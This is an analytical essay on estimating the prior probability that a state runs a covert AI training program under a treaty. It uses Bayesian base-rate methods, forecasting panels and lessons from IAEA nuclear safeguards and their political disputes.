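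The reports also show that the secrecy was imperfect, since officials on three continents knew enough about the campaign to describe it while it was apparently still going on. A covert training program would have to keep its secret from the same officials, and probably from more of them. But officials can know that a ministry is procuring chips without knowing which building the chips are in. Epoch AI notes that its detection rate is higher than for some other kinds of illicit trade because catching one repeat offender also reveals that person's earlier shipments. A verifier who learns about chips this way learns about them late, sometimes after the chips have been used to complete a training run.

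So far, smugglers have had to evade American investigators and foreign customs officers, but not the Chinese police. Under a treaty that required declarations, a covert program would also have to hide its chips from inspectors inside China and from most of the Chinese officials who deal with them. If Beijing enforced the rules, open dealing would end and chips would be harder to gather. Researchers would also lose the market evidence behind half of Epoch AI's estimate, so outsiders might know less about undeclared chips after a treaty than they do now.

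A company that declares smuggled chips already in China admits to having bought them, and may expose its suppliers to prosecution abroad. Some owners would probably stay silent for that reason alone, even if they had no plan to train anything above the limit. Inspectors who found 5,000 undeclared chips could not easily tell whether they belonged to a frightened company or a covert program. If the agreement let owners declare chips without penalty, whatever their origin, fewer innocent owners would have a reason to hide them, and an undeclared cluster would be much stronger evidence of cheating.

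## Turning the parts into a probability

An estimator can turn motive, capability and opportunity into a prior by giving each a probability and multiplying them. One who distrusts that method can instead extrapolate from a short list of past cases or ask a panel of forecasters. All three methods require some guesswork, but at different points.

### Multiplying the steps

With motive expressed as the chance that a state attempts a program, the probability of all three together is

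$$p = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{capable} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{gathers the means} \mid \text{attempt, capable})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Take a large AI power and a period of ten years. Suppose an estimator sees a 30% chance that the government attempts a program, a 90% chance that a government which attempts one has the engineers, and a 50% chance that it then collects enough undeclared hardware. The prior is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 13.5%.

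The conditions matter because the factors are not independent. A government is more likely to attempt a program if it already knows where the chips will come from, and one that badly wants a program will try harder to get them. Suppose the estimator cannot tell which of two kinds of government is in power and considers them equally likely. A determined government has a 50% chance of attempting a program and an 80% chance of being able to gather the means. For a reluctant one, the chances are 10% and 20%. The averages are 30% and 50%, the same as the figures above. But most attempts come from determined governments, so the chance of being able to gather the means given an attempt is 70%, and the prior is 18.9%. An estimator who uses the overall chance that a state could get the chips, instead of the chance given that it had decided to try, will usually set the prior too low.

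The last factor is also easy to underestimate when a state has several ways to get chips. Baker and colleagues write that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational cheater takes the route where detection is least likely, though they allow for exceptions such as a weak spot that is expensive to exploit. By the same reasoning, the estimator should consider the state's best source of chips, not a typical one. If smuggling would supply enough with 50% probability, undeclared domestic production with 30% and misreported stocks with 10%, the factor is at least 50%, although the average is 30%. If the state can try all three and they fail independently, it rises to about 69%. A leak that exposes one source would probably endanger the others, so the right figure is likely between 50% and 69%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced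 worldwide, which limits how large a hidden cluster could be but doesn't give the probability that a particular state could get enough chips.

Long chains have the opposite problem to multiple sources and can make the prior too low. Someone might split "gathers the means" into six steps: buying the chips, moving them, finding a building, powering it, recruiting staff and keeping the staff quiet. If each step is given 80%, all six together have a probability of 26%, and the prior falls from 13.5% to 7.1%. Part of this drop is usually a mistake. A state that has managed five difficult steps is probably competent enough for the sixth, and one that gets stuck can often find another way. Estimating the whole factor directly as well is a useful check, and if the two estimates disagree, the reason is worth finding.

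A historical base rate can replace part of the product, depending on whether it measures attempts or successful programs. Most of the nine nuclear programs inside the NPT never produced a bomb, so their rate estimates the chance of an attempt and still has to be multiplied by capability and opportunity. Russia's banned missile and the Soviet biological program both produced weapons, so a rate based on them already reflects the obstacles those programs faced. Multiplying that rate by capability and opportunity would count the obstacles twice.

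### Counting concealment once

A more serious double count involves the miss probability $m$. The prior covers everything up to the moment the search begins, including the difficulty a state may face in getting chips past customs officers and hiding the purchases from foreign intelligence. $m$ is the chance that the search then misses the finished site.

Chains of steps often end with a step like "and nobody finds out". The probability of that step is $m$, so including it in the prior counts $m$ twice when the prior is updated on a search. With a prior of 13.5% and a search that misses 20% of programs, a clean result leaves a posterior of 3.0%. If the estimator had already multiplied the prior by a 20% chance of staying hidden, it would have started at 2.7%, and the same result would appear to lower it to 0.6%.

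People who worry about cheating are more likely to make the reverse error. Suppose analysts realize that a state could put a data center under a factory, where satellites would probably miss it, and they raise $m$ from 0.2 to 0.4. The posterior rises from 3.0% to 5.9%. They may then also judge a program more likely to exist and double the prior to 27%, which raises the posterior to 12.9%. Doubling the prior makes sense only if the government also knows about the hiding place and is twice as likely to have a program because of it. If the original 30% chance of an attempt already assumed a government that expected to get away with it, the analysts have counted the hiding place twice.

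*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* deliberately lets concealment affect both the chance of detection and the frequency of attempts. Its model has an index of how far the technology for hiding a nuclear program is ahead of the technology for finding one. As the index rises, the chance of detection falls, and in one version of the model attempts also become more frequent, up to four times the normal rate. In the scenario with the fastest AI progress, adding this response raises the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years from 0.40 to 1.44, so nearly three-quarters of that total comes from an assumption about how governments would react. The paper acknowledges that the size of the reaction was chosen because it seemed plausible, without a precedent to measure it from.

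### Estimating from ten cases

Suppose an estimator finds ten agreements comparable to an AI treaty and no covert violation of any of them. The observed rate is zero, but a prior of zero would be unreasonable because Bayes' rule could never raise it, whatever inspectors found later.

Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest remedy. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains it with Laplace's own puzzle: if all you know is that the sun has risen on each of $N$ days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the event has a fixed but unknown probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. For $s$ violations in $n$ cases, the chance of a violation in the next case is then

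$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with a violation and one without. Ten real cases without a violation then give a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%.

The Jeffreys prior starts with more weight on probabilities close to 0 and 1, which suits events that almost never or almost always happen. It amounts to adding half a violation and half a clean case:

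$$\frac{s+\tfrac{1}{2}}{n+1}$$

Ten clean cases now give 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

The exact 95% upper bound is the violation rate $u$ at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For ten clean cases, $(1-u)^{10} = 0.05$, which gives $u = 26\%$. This is the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible given the record, so using it as a prior would be very pessimistic.

| Record | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
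|---|---|---|---|
| No violations in 10 cases | 8.3% | 4.5% | 26% |
| One violation in 10 cases | 16.7% | 13.6% | 39% |
| No violations in 100 cases | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Ten cases are too few to narrow the answer much. From the same clean record, one official could quote 4.5% and another 26% without either making an arithmetic mistake. More cases lower all three figures, but Laplace's figure stays nearly twice Jeffreys's as long as there are no violations. A single violation brings the two much closer together, because the data then matter more than the imaginary cases.

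The same rules can estimate $m$ from the clean record of the strongest nuclear verification systems. That record covers at most a few known attempts to cheat, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). If there were three, the chance of missing the next attempt is 20% under Laplace's rule and 12.5% under Jeffreys. The upper bound is 63%, so even a system that misses more than half of all attempts could plausibly have caught all three.

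### Choosing the assumptions openly

Both rules start by giving the event a 50% chance. Davidson thinks this is their main flaw when applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. This starting point is even less reasonable for treaty cheating. If each year counts as a case and there is no evidence yet, Laplace's rule implies a 91% chance of at least one violation within a decade.

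Davidson's alternative, the "semi-informative prior", keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but makes the estimator choose four inputs and defend them:

- The first-trial probability $f$ is the chance of the event on the first try, before any record exists.
- The number of virtual successes $v$ controls how quickly a run of trials without the event lowers that chance.
- The start date determines when the record begins.
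- The trial definition determines what counts as one try, such as a calendar year.

After $n$ trials without the event, the probability on the next one is

$$\frac{v}{v/f + n}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $f = 1/2$ and $v = 1$. The Jeffreys prior has the same $f$ with $v = 1/2$.

For an AI treaty, a trial could be one year of one state's membership, starting when the treaty takes effect. With $f$ at 1%, roughly the yearly rate of hidden weapons under the US-Russian treaties, and $v = 1$, five years without a program would lower the yearly chance from 1% to only 0.95%. With $f$ at 5%, the same five years would lower it to 4%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of $f$, as Davidson also found for AGI. After comparing several reference classes, Davidson favored an $f$ between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, which is still a tenfold range.

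The definition of a trial can matter almost as much. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when trials were calendar years and 15% when they were increases in the computing power used to develop AI. These 2021 forecasts are now mainly useful as an illustration of the method. Someone estimating treaty cheating might count crises between the two powers instead of years, if crises are when governments reconsider their promises. A quiet decade would then contain very few trials, so it would be weaker evidence that the treaty is safe.

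Semi-informative priors fit covert programs less well than AGI. Davidson could assume that everyone would know whether AGI had been developed, but a year without a reported violation might still contain a hidden one. If monitors would detect only half of all programs, ten years without a report provide about as much evidence as five years in which everyone knew there was no program.

### Asking a panel

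An estimator without good data can also ask people, using structured elicitation, a set procedure for collecting each participant's judgment before the group discusses them. One version is the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants first make private forecasts. They then see each other's numbers and reasons, discuss them, and forecast again, and the organizers average the final answers. The protocol comes from the Delphi method but does not require the group to agree.

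*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop that used this protocol to forecast whether a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, supposing that such a system appears in the United States by 2035. Like the question of whether a government would cheat, this one is about a single government decision on AI with no close precedent, so it poses a similar problem for forecasters.

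Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online session. After some training, they entered their forecasts and reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. The organizers also showed them data on 35 American technologies in five reference classes. The share developed by government-led projects was 23% for past AI developments, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific technologies, and 78% for very expensive projects.

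The final forecasts averaged 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideally informed forecaster. On average, the range was 11% to 61%.

A statistical tool that gave the five reference classes equal weight produced 59%, with a range of 21% to 88%. The panel's estimate was well below 59%, partly because four participants thought the system might arrive too soon for a slow-moving government to build it, and four expected the US government to prefer a supporting role. Eight of the 11 participants said the data had raised their estimates, but mostly by small amounts, and the discussion left their ranges about as wide as before. Someone who trusts historical frequencies could reasonably start closer to 59%. The workshop doesn't show which figure is better, and only a handful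 of studies provide evidence that such panels are accurate over many years.

The organizers asked each participant for an overall probability and for the probabilities of five separate scenarios that should add up to it. The sum matched the overall probability exactly for seven participants, was within one percentage point for three, and was off by eight points for one. A panel on covert training could make the same check by asking for the prior directly as well as for the three factors in the product. On another question, several participants at first overlooked that they were supposed to assume a government-led project existed. Panelists estimating the three factors would be prone to the same mistake, because two of the factors are conditional probabilities.

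### What forecasters have and have not asked

There seems to be no public forecast of the chance that a state would run a covert AI training program or secretly break an AI treaty. The available forecasts are about related questions, and using one of them as a prior would be a mistake.

*Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, includes one on whether the United States and China will both join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The forecast was 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. These numbers should not be multiplied into the prior, which already assumes that a treaty exists. Multiplying 25% by a 13.5% prior gives 3.4%, the chance that there will be a treaty and that this state will cheat on it. Inspectors working under a treaty need the 13.5%, the chance that the state will cheat once the treaty exists.

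Two other figures come from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A recommends a deal between the United States and China. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. The second figure doesn't set an upper or lower bound on the chance of cheating, because a deal can collapse when a new president withdraws, even if nobody has cheated, and can last for years while a secret program goes undiscovered.

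The group's range for how much computing power China could divert is more relevant, but it helps only with the last factor in the product. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modeling of covert projects a "best guess" and reports that many team members had different intuitions about it.

The gap may exist partly because forecasting sites need questions they can eventually settle, and a successful covert program might never come to light. A question about whether investigators will discover a program by 2035 could be settled, but the forecast would depend on both the chance that a program exists and the chance that investigators find it.

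### How a prior goes out of date

If a state has a constant chance $s$ of starting a program in any year, the chance that it starts at least one in $T$ years is

$$1 - (1-s)^T$$

At 2% a year, this is 18% over ten years.

A search that finds nothing becomes less reassuring over time because new programs can start. Suppose the probability that a program exists is 2% after the search, the chance of a new start is 2% a year, and programs do not shut down. Without another search, the probability rises to about 4% after one year and 11% after five.

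Yearly searches can keep the probability of a clandestine program low, but how low depends on why searches miss programs. If each search independently misses 20% of programs, the probability stays at about 0.5% after each clean result. But a site that escapes one search will often escape the next for the same reason. If one program in five is permanently undetectable and inspectors always find the others, the probability is about 4% after ten years of clean searches.

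*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* uses a rate of 5% a year for a covert nuclear program starting anywhere in the world. This is based partly on the assumption that about ten advanced states know how to produce nuclear material and that each has a 0.5% yearly chance of starting a covert program. The paper also counts four clandestine efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two began before 1991, which leaves two starts in 34 years, or about 6% a year.

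The 6% figure is a rate of discoveries, so its closeness to 5% is less reassuring than it looks. If only half of all programs were discovered, the rate of starts would be 12%. The paper also defends the 5% because it reproduces the roughly 90% detection probability that nuclear safeguards aim for, but a detection probability does not show how often states start programs. Kaplow's data on NPT members point to a rate about six times higher, around three new programs a decade, although they include the Cold War and efforts that never got far. A gap of about that size is to be expected when two careful counts use different periods and definitions.

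The model converts its expected number of undetected attempts, $R$, into the probability of at least one, $1 - e^{-R}$. In its slowest scenario for AI progress, $R$ is 0.17 over ten years, which gives a probability of 16%. With $R$ at 1.44, the probability is 76%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the paper acknowledges that those of real governments are not. If one state's program provokes another's, the same expected number of attempts will come in clusters, and a decade with none will be more likely than the formula implies.

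### Mixing the records

An estimator can usually average several reference classes, weighting each by how closely it resembles the case at hand. Over ten years, the NPT record suggests a prior of about 1.6% for one state, hidden weapons under the US-Russian treaties suggest 9%, and the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, one case in 51 years, suggests 18%. The table shows three sets of weights and the posterior for each after a search that would miss 20% of programs finds nothing. It treats each rate as a complete prior, which slightly overstates the NPT's share because most of the programs in the NPT record failed.

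| NPT | US-Russian treaties | Biological convention | Ten-year prior | After a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 8.6% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 12.8% | 2.8% |

An estimator who expects strong inspections might choose the first row, while one who expects almost none would be closer to the last. The mixed figures differ by a factor of just over two, although the records behind them differ by a factor of 11. A mixture is therefore more stable than a single reference class, but it may not be more accurate, because all three records could be poor guides to AI.

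Davidson mixes priors in the same way. The central AGI estimate puts 30% of the weight on each of three trial definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. A treaty estimate could similarly put some weight on the government being one that would never cheat, perhaps because it is too afraid of losing control of AI. Giving that possibility 20% would lower the 8.6% in the middle row to 6.9%.

Davidson then adjusts the weights according to how well each prior predicted what happened. The adjustment is small when an event was unlikely under every prior and did not happen. If we somehow knew for certain that a state had complied for ten years, the weights in the middle row would move from 30, 50 and 20% to about 32, 50 and 18%, and the prior for the next decade would fall only from 8.6% to 8.2%. This assumes that each record's rate is fixed, so ten years of compliance change only the weights.

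A range shows better than a single number how much the prior depends on its inputs. Davidson reported a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with other plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%, and listed the inputs behind each figure so that readers could substitute their own. Someone estimating the chance of covert training could similarly report a prior of about 9%, with a range of 2% to 18%, and name the record behind each end. Such a range reflects different assumptions and is not a confidence interval, so the true chance could lie outside it.

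The range is also a check on the product formula. If the estimates of 90% for capability and 50% for gathering the means are right, a prior of 9% implies a 20% chance of an attempt. Anyone who estimates 30% instead should be able to explain why this government would be more willing to cheat than Moscow was.

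## How nuclear inspectors rate states without stating a probability

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. Every year the IAEA has to judge whether states are hiding nuclear work, and it reports its judgment in words, without a probability. It still needs something very like a prior to decide how closely to inspect each state.

### From declared material to the whole state

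For about 20 years after the NPT took effect, the IAEA mainly checked material that states had declared. In its first annual report on inspections, covering 1976, the agency found that none of the 40 states it had inspected had diverted a "significant quantity" (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium). The wording of this yearly statement barely changed until the 1990s, according to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2021).

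After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium by several methods and could have had a bomb by autumn 1993. The IAEA admitted in its next annual report that states could break their agreements undetected, particularly at undeclared sites. It had hardly looked for such sites, so its probability of missing one had been close to 1.

The agency then began to ask whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Its agreements with NPT members already covered all their nuclear material, and in 1992 its Board of Governors confirmed that this included undeclared material. But inspectors lacked the access and information to check. The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, gives them much more of both. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses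 no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples elsewhere.

For a state with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. For a state without one, its conclusion covers only declared material. According to *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the IAEA draws the broader conclusion when it has finished its evaluations and found no indications of diversion or of undeclared material or activities.

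When inspectors find no indications of undeclared activity, their conclusion also depends on the prior probability of such activity and the probability that they missed it. The IAEA publishes neither, so two states with very different priors could receive the same conclusion.

A state can also lose the broader conclusion without doing anything suspicious. The IAEA could no longer draw it for one state in 2019, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). Mayhew identifies the state as Libya, where inspectors could not reach every site during the civil war.

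### From possible routes to an inspection plan

Since 2001 the IAEA has written individual inspection plans for states, called state-level approaches, and by the end of 2019 it had them for 131 states. The agency's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how a team of agency staff prepares one.

The team begins with the same three aims for every state whose agreement covers all its nuclear material. Inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

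The next step is acquisition path analysis. The team lists the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain weapons material and judges how readily and how quickly it could complete each one. For example, a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another hidden site. The team sets a separate objective for detecting each step. The diversion and the irradiation happen at sites inspectors already visit, so inspectors might expose this route even if they never find the workshop.

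The team then ranks the objectives. A step gets more attention if it involves material that is nearly ready for a weapon, if it lies on many routes, if the state has the skills for it, or if inspectors have a good way of detecting it. The team uses the ranking to decide how often inspectors visit and how much they check, and sets this out in an annual plan. Afterwards, the team compares the results with everything else the agency knows about the state. The agency asks the government to explain any discrepancy before drawing a conclusion.

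Under the older rules, the IAEA inspected a given type of plant the same way in every state. The rules set detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, so the 90% that people often cite as the aim of nuclear safeguards is only the highest of three levels. The deadline for noticing a loss was one month for material that could go almost directly into a weapon, three months for the same material in irradiated fuel, and a year for material that needed more processing. The IAEA notes that the rules assumed any state might have everything it needed to build a bomb, which amounts to a uniform prior about capability.

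The individual plans depart furthest from those rules for states that hold the broader conclusion. Inspectors do not have to cover every objective on every route each year in these states, and they generally do less there. Suppose this lowers the chance of detecting a new program from 80% to 50%. If the chance that the state starts one that year is 0.16%, the average NPT rate, the chance that a new program exists and goes undetected rises from 0.03% to 0.08%. In a state with a 2% chance of starting one, it rises from 0.4% to 1%. Doing less is reasonable only if the broader conclusion identifies states that are unlikely to cheat.

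The agency has recently made the process more mechanical. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec et al., 2026) describes software that applies the same coverage goals to every path analysis and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections needed to meet them.

### What inspectors may take into account

The IAEA lets its teams consider six facts about a state when they write and carry out a plan, and it calls this list exhaustive.

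| State-specific factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Type of agreement and latest conclusion | Additional Protocol in force, broader conclusion drawn |
| Nuclear industry and related technical capabilities | Reactors, stocks of material, ability to build enrichment plants |
| Technical quality of the state's own accounting system | Its own inspections, accuracy of its data |
| Whether certain inspection methods are possible | Remote monitoring, unannounced visits |
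| Cooperation with the agency | Late reports, delayed access, slow visas |
| The agency's past experience in the state | Unresolved discrepancies, power cuts, local security |

Motive is not one of the six factors. In 2013 the IAEA wrote that path analysis involves no judgment about whether a state intends to follow any route, and that the factors leave out political considerations and are "not used to rate or grade States". Inspectors may therefore consider capability and opportunity, but not whether the government would want a bomb.

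Some evidence about motive still affects inspections. A government with something to hide is more likely to delay visas or leave questions unanswered, and poor cooperation can lead to more inspections. The safeguards specialist Jill Cooley, whom Mayhew quotes, points out that poor cooperation doesn't change the routes open to a state, so it should not change what inspectors look for. Inspectors can respond to a government's conduct without saying what they infer from it.

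### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

At an IAEA Board meeting in June 2012, Russia objected that the state-level approach was arbitrary and subjective. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) reported that most people were unsure why Russia objected, since the IAEA inspects very little there. Other governments also had questions, and the agency wrote its 2013 and 2014 reports in response.

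The fullest account of the Russian position is a speech that Russia's representative gave in Vienna in October 2014. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, praised the old rules because they treated the same kind of plant alike in every state with the same obligations, whatever the state's politics. He called two of the six factors, cooperation and past experience, subjective because they depend on the opinion of the agency's staff. He thought "related technical capabilities" was so vague that almost anything could count.

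A second complaint was discrimination. Hibbs (2012), for *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, was told that Moscow resented that South Korea had escaped a finding of noncompliance in 2005 despite not reporting that it had enriched uranium with a laser, while Iran faced heavy pressure for its own unreported work. Some developing countries worried about the factor on accounting systems because theirs were likely to be the weakest.

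Russia also feared that intelligence agencies would steer the inspectors. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in noncompliance, based largely on American intelligence. Berdennikov warned that some governments might want to turn the safeguards department into a branch of their intelligence services. Russia wanted the agency to disclose where outside information came from, defend that information in open discussion at the Board, and use only what governments and others had submitted officially.

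The IAEA replied that outside information is a very small part of what it uses. It checks every item against other evidence, has found some tips unreliable, and always approaches the state concerned first. It promised that the new approach would create no new rights or obligations, that staff would follow uniform procedures, and that committees would review their work. It defined cooperation by things that leave a record, such as whether reports arrive on time and whether inspectors get visas. Berdennikov welcomed several of these assurances but still wanted a tighter definition of the factors.

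Most people Hibbs asked in 2012 thought the dispute was really about Russia's relations with the West. Hibbs (2014) recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that Russia had itself supplied outside information when it suited Moscow. It told the agency about South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s, and in 2002 it backed up the agency's doubts about American claims on Iraq. The objection could still be a good one even if Russia raised it for political reasons.

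The reply on cooperation seems only partly successful. Anyone can count late reports, but someone still has to decide how many justify another inspection. Careful checking of intelligence protects states from false tips, but it doesn't correct for some states attracting more tips than others. If two states are equally likely to hide a program and a powerful rival watches only one of them, the agency is more likely to find a program in the watched state, even if every tip is true.

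### Attempts to calculate the risk

The IAEA ranks the routes a state could take to weapons material without estimating the chance that it will take one. Listner, Canty and colleagues, a group based mainly at the Jülich research center in Germany, have tried to quantify the whole analysis. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* represents all the routes as a network. Each step is one of four kinds: diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, importing in secret, or processing at a hidden site.

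Experts grade each step from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the step's weight, and the length $l_i$ of route $i$ is the sum of its weights. If $l_1$ is the length of the shortest route, success on route $i$ is worth

$$d_i = \frac{l_1}{l_i}$$

The easiest route is therefore worth 1, and one twice as long is worth 0.5. The state complies if the chance of detection is high enough that, on every route, the expected loss from being caught, which is $b$ times that chance, exceeds the expected gain. With $b = 1$, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of detecting the easiest route, but only a better than 33% chance of detecting one twice as long. The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own, and the cheapest inspection plan that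 leads the state to comply.

This avoids the need for a prior by assuming that any state would cheat if it benefited. If analysts use the same $b$ for every state, two states with the same nuclear industry get the same inspections, however different their governments are. Listner and colleagues call the goal "differentiation without discrimination". The drawback is that $d_i$ measures how easily a state could make a bomb, but not how much its government wants one. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) uses the Iran nuclear deal as a case study for the method.

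The weakest input is the miss probability for hidden sites. Listner and colleagues suggest four ways to estimate it and acknowledge problems with each:

- Analysts could borrow the 10% miss probability that inspectors can achieve at declared sites, although almost nothing could confirm that it applies to hidden ones.
- They could count past failures and successes, but there are very few known cases.
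- They could estimate the chance of error at each of five stages of intelligence work, from planning to passing on the results. If each stage fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process misses 41% of programs.
- They could use Bayes' rule, starting from the signs that each kind of hidden work would leave, but this requires a prior for the work itself.

The group calls the choice of prior an unsolved problem. To avoid discrimination, inspectors would have to use the same prior for every state, which "hardly reflects reality".

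The model also multiplies the probabilities of missing each step on a route as if the misses were independent, which probably understates the chance that inspectors miss the whole route.

### Equal treatment or better aim

An international AI inspectorate would have to choose between using the same prior for every state and using a different one for each. Suppose it can carry out a total of ten inspections a year across ten capable states, and each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding a program if the state has one. The inspectorate believes that one state has a 10% chance of running a covert training program and the other nine have a 1% chance each. The table compares dividing the inspections equally with the division that would miss the fewest programs if those beliefs were right.

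| Inspections | Programs missed, if the beliefs are right | Programs missed, if all ten states have a 1.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One in each state | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Four in the suspect state, one in each of six others, none in three | 0.066 | 0.115 |

Tailoring reduces the expected number of missed programs by 30% if the inspectorate is right about the states and raises it by 21% if the states are all alike. It also leaves three states with no inspections, which might tempt them to start a program. The inspectorate could choose those three at random and in secret, so that each of the nine would still face a one-in-three chance of detection.

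The political damage is harder to reduce. To explain why one government gets four inspections, the inspectorate would more or less have to say that this government is ten times as likely to cheat as its neighbors. The government would probably respond as Russia did, and it might refuse to sign in the first place.

The IAEA's compromise, tailoring inspections to a state's capability and not its motive, would carry over fairly well to AI. An AI inspectorate could send most of its inspectors to the United States and China because they have the most chips, without implying that either is dishonest. The four types of steps in the Jülich model also have close equivalents: moving declared chips to another site, misusing a declared data center, importing smuggled chips, and building a hidden chip factory or data center. This method could not justify treating two equally capable states differently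 because one seems more likely to cheat.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

Someone still has to decide when a suspicion justifies a visit. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, would leave part of that decision to an automatic rule. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and propose a new organization with three layers:

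- A global monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with whatever developers report voluntarily.
- Inspectors would visit the largest data centers routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or at a member's request.
- Some anomalies in computing would trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

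The automatic trigger addresses a weakness in older treaties. Many let one member demand an inspection of another, but according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, members tend not to use this right against a violator backed by a great power.

A trigger that works the same way everywhere needs no prior for any particular state, but setting its sensitivity requires a view of how likely hidden programs are across all states. Suppose the network monitors 5,000 large electricity users, one of which is a hidden data center. If the trigger flags hidden sites 60% of the time and innocent ones 2% of the time, it will produce about 100 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 170 will be real. Nearly all the inspection trips would be wasted, but because inspectors would so often visit innocent sites, a visit would no longer be an accusation. A less sensitive trigger would save money but miss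 more programs and make each visit look more like an accusation.

The proposal leaves calibrating the triggers for later work. The triggers would also be hard to apply equally in practice. States with old power grids or poor records would probably set them off more often than other states, which is close to what developing countries feared about the IAEA's accounting factor. A government that knew the threshold could stay just below it.

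### No material to weigh

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on accounting. The IAEA receives around 700,000 entries a year in states' reports on their nuclear material. Its staff match one state's shipments with another's receipts and compare the operators' measurements with their own. A plant's opening stock plus what came in minus what went out should equal its closing stock, apart from measurement error. This accounting remains the main basis for concluding that nobody has diverted declared material.

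Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but an AI agreement would limit training, and training doesn't use up chips. After a month on a forbidden run, the same chips would be in the same racks and the inventory would still balance. Irradiating or enriching uranium, by contrast, changes its isotopes, which is how inspectors used samples to show that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false. The significant quantity of plutonium has also stayed at 8 kilograms, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability may fall sixfold in a year.

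Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe further differences between AI inspection and nuclear or chemical inspection. A chemical inspector can check whether sarin is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. People who can make that judgment are expensive. Senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. Inspection rules would also need constant revision because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

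Sealed meters could measure some flows at declared data centers, but power use alone would not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. At undeclared sites, an AI inspectorate would have almost nothing to measure and would have to rely on satellite images, customs data and tips from intelligence agencies. It therefore could not give its critics the answer the IAEA gave Russia, that outside information was a very small part of its evidence.

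## Why people with different priors read the same clean search differently

Two governments could receive the same clean satellite pictures, power readings and inspection reports and still disagree about whether a covert training program exists. They may differ only in their priors, or they may also disagree about how good the search was. Further searches will eventually remove a disagreement that comes only from priors, but they may never remove one about the quality of the search.

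### When only the priors differ

A relaxed verifier might start with a prior of 2% and a suspicious one with a prior of 40%. Both agree that a search misses 20% of programs, raises no false alarms, and is independent of other searches. Each clean search therefore multiplies both verifiers' odds that a program exists by 0.2.

| Clean searches | Relaxed verifier | Suspicious verifier | Gap in percentage points |
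|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 40% | 38 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 11.8% | 11.4 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 2.6% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The suspicious verifier's odds stay about 33 times as high as the other verifier's, but after three clean searches both put the probability of a program below 1%.

The gap between two people's estimates can also widen before it narrows. One clean search lowers a 99% estimate that a program exists to 95%, and a 50% estimate to 17%. The gap grows from 49 points to 79, although the search changes both people's odds by the same factor. An onlooker might think the first person was ignoring the evidence. After five such searches, the estimates are about 3% and 0.03%.

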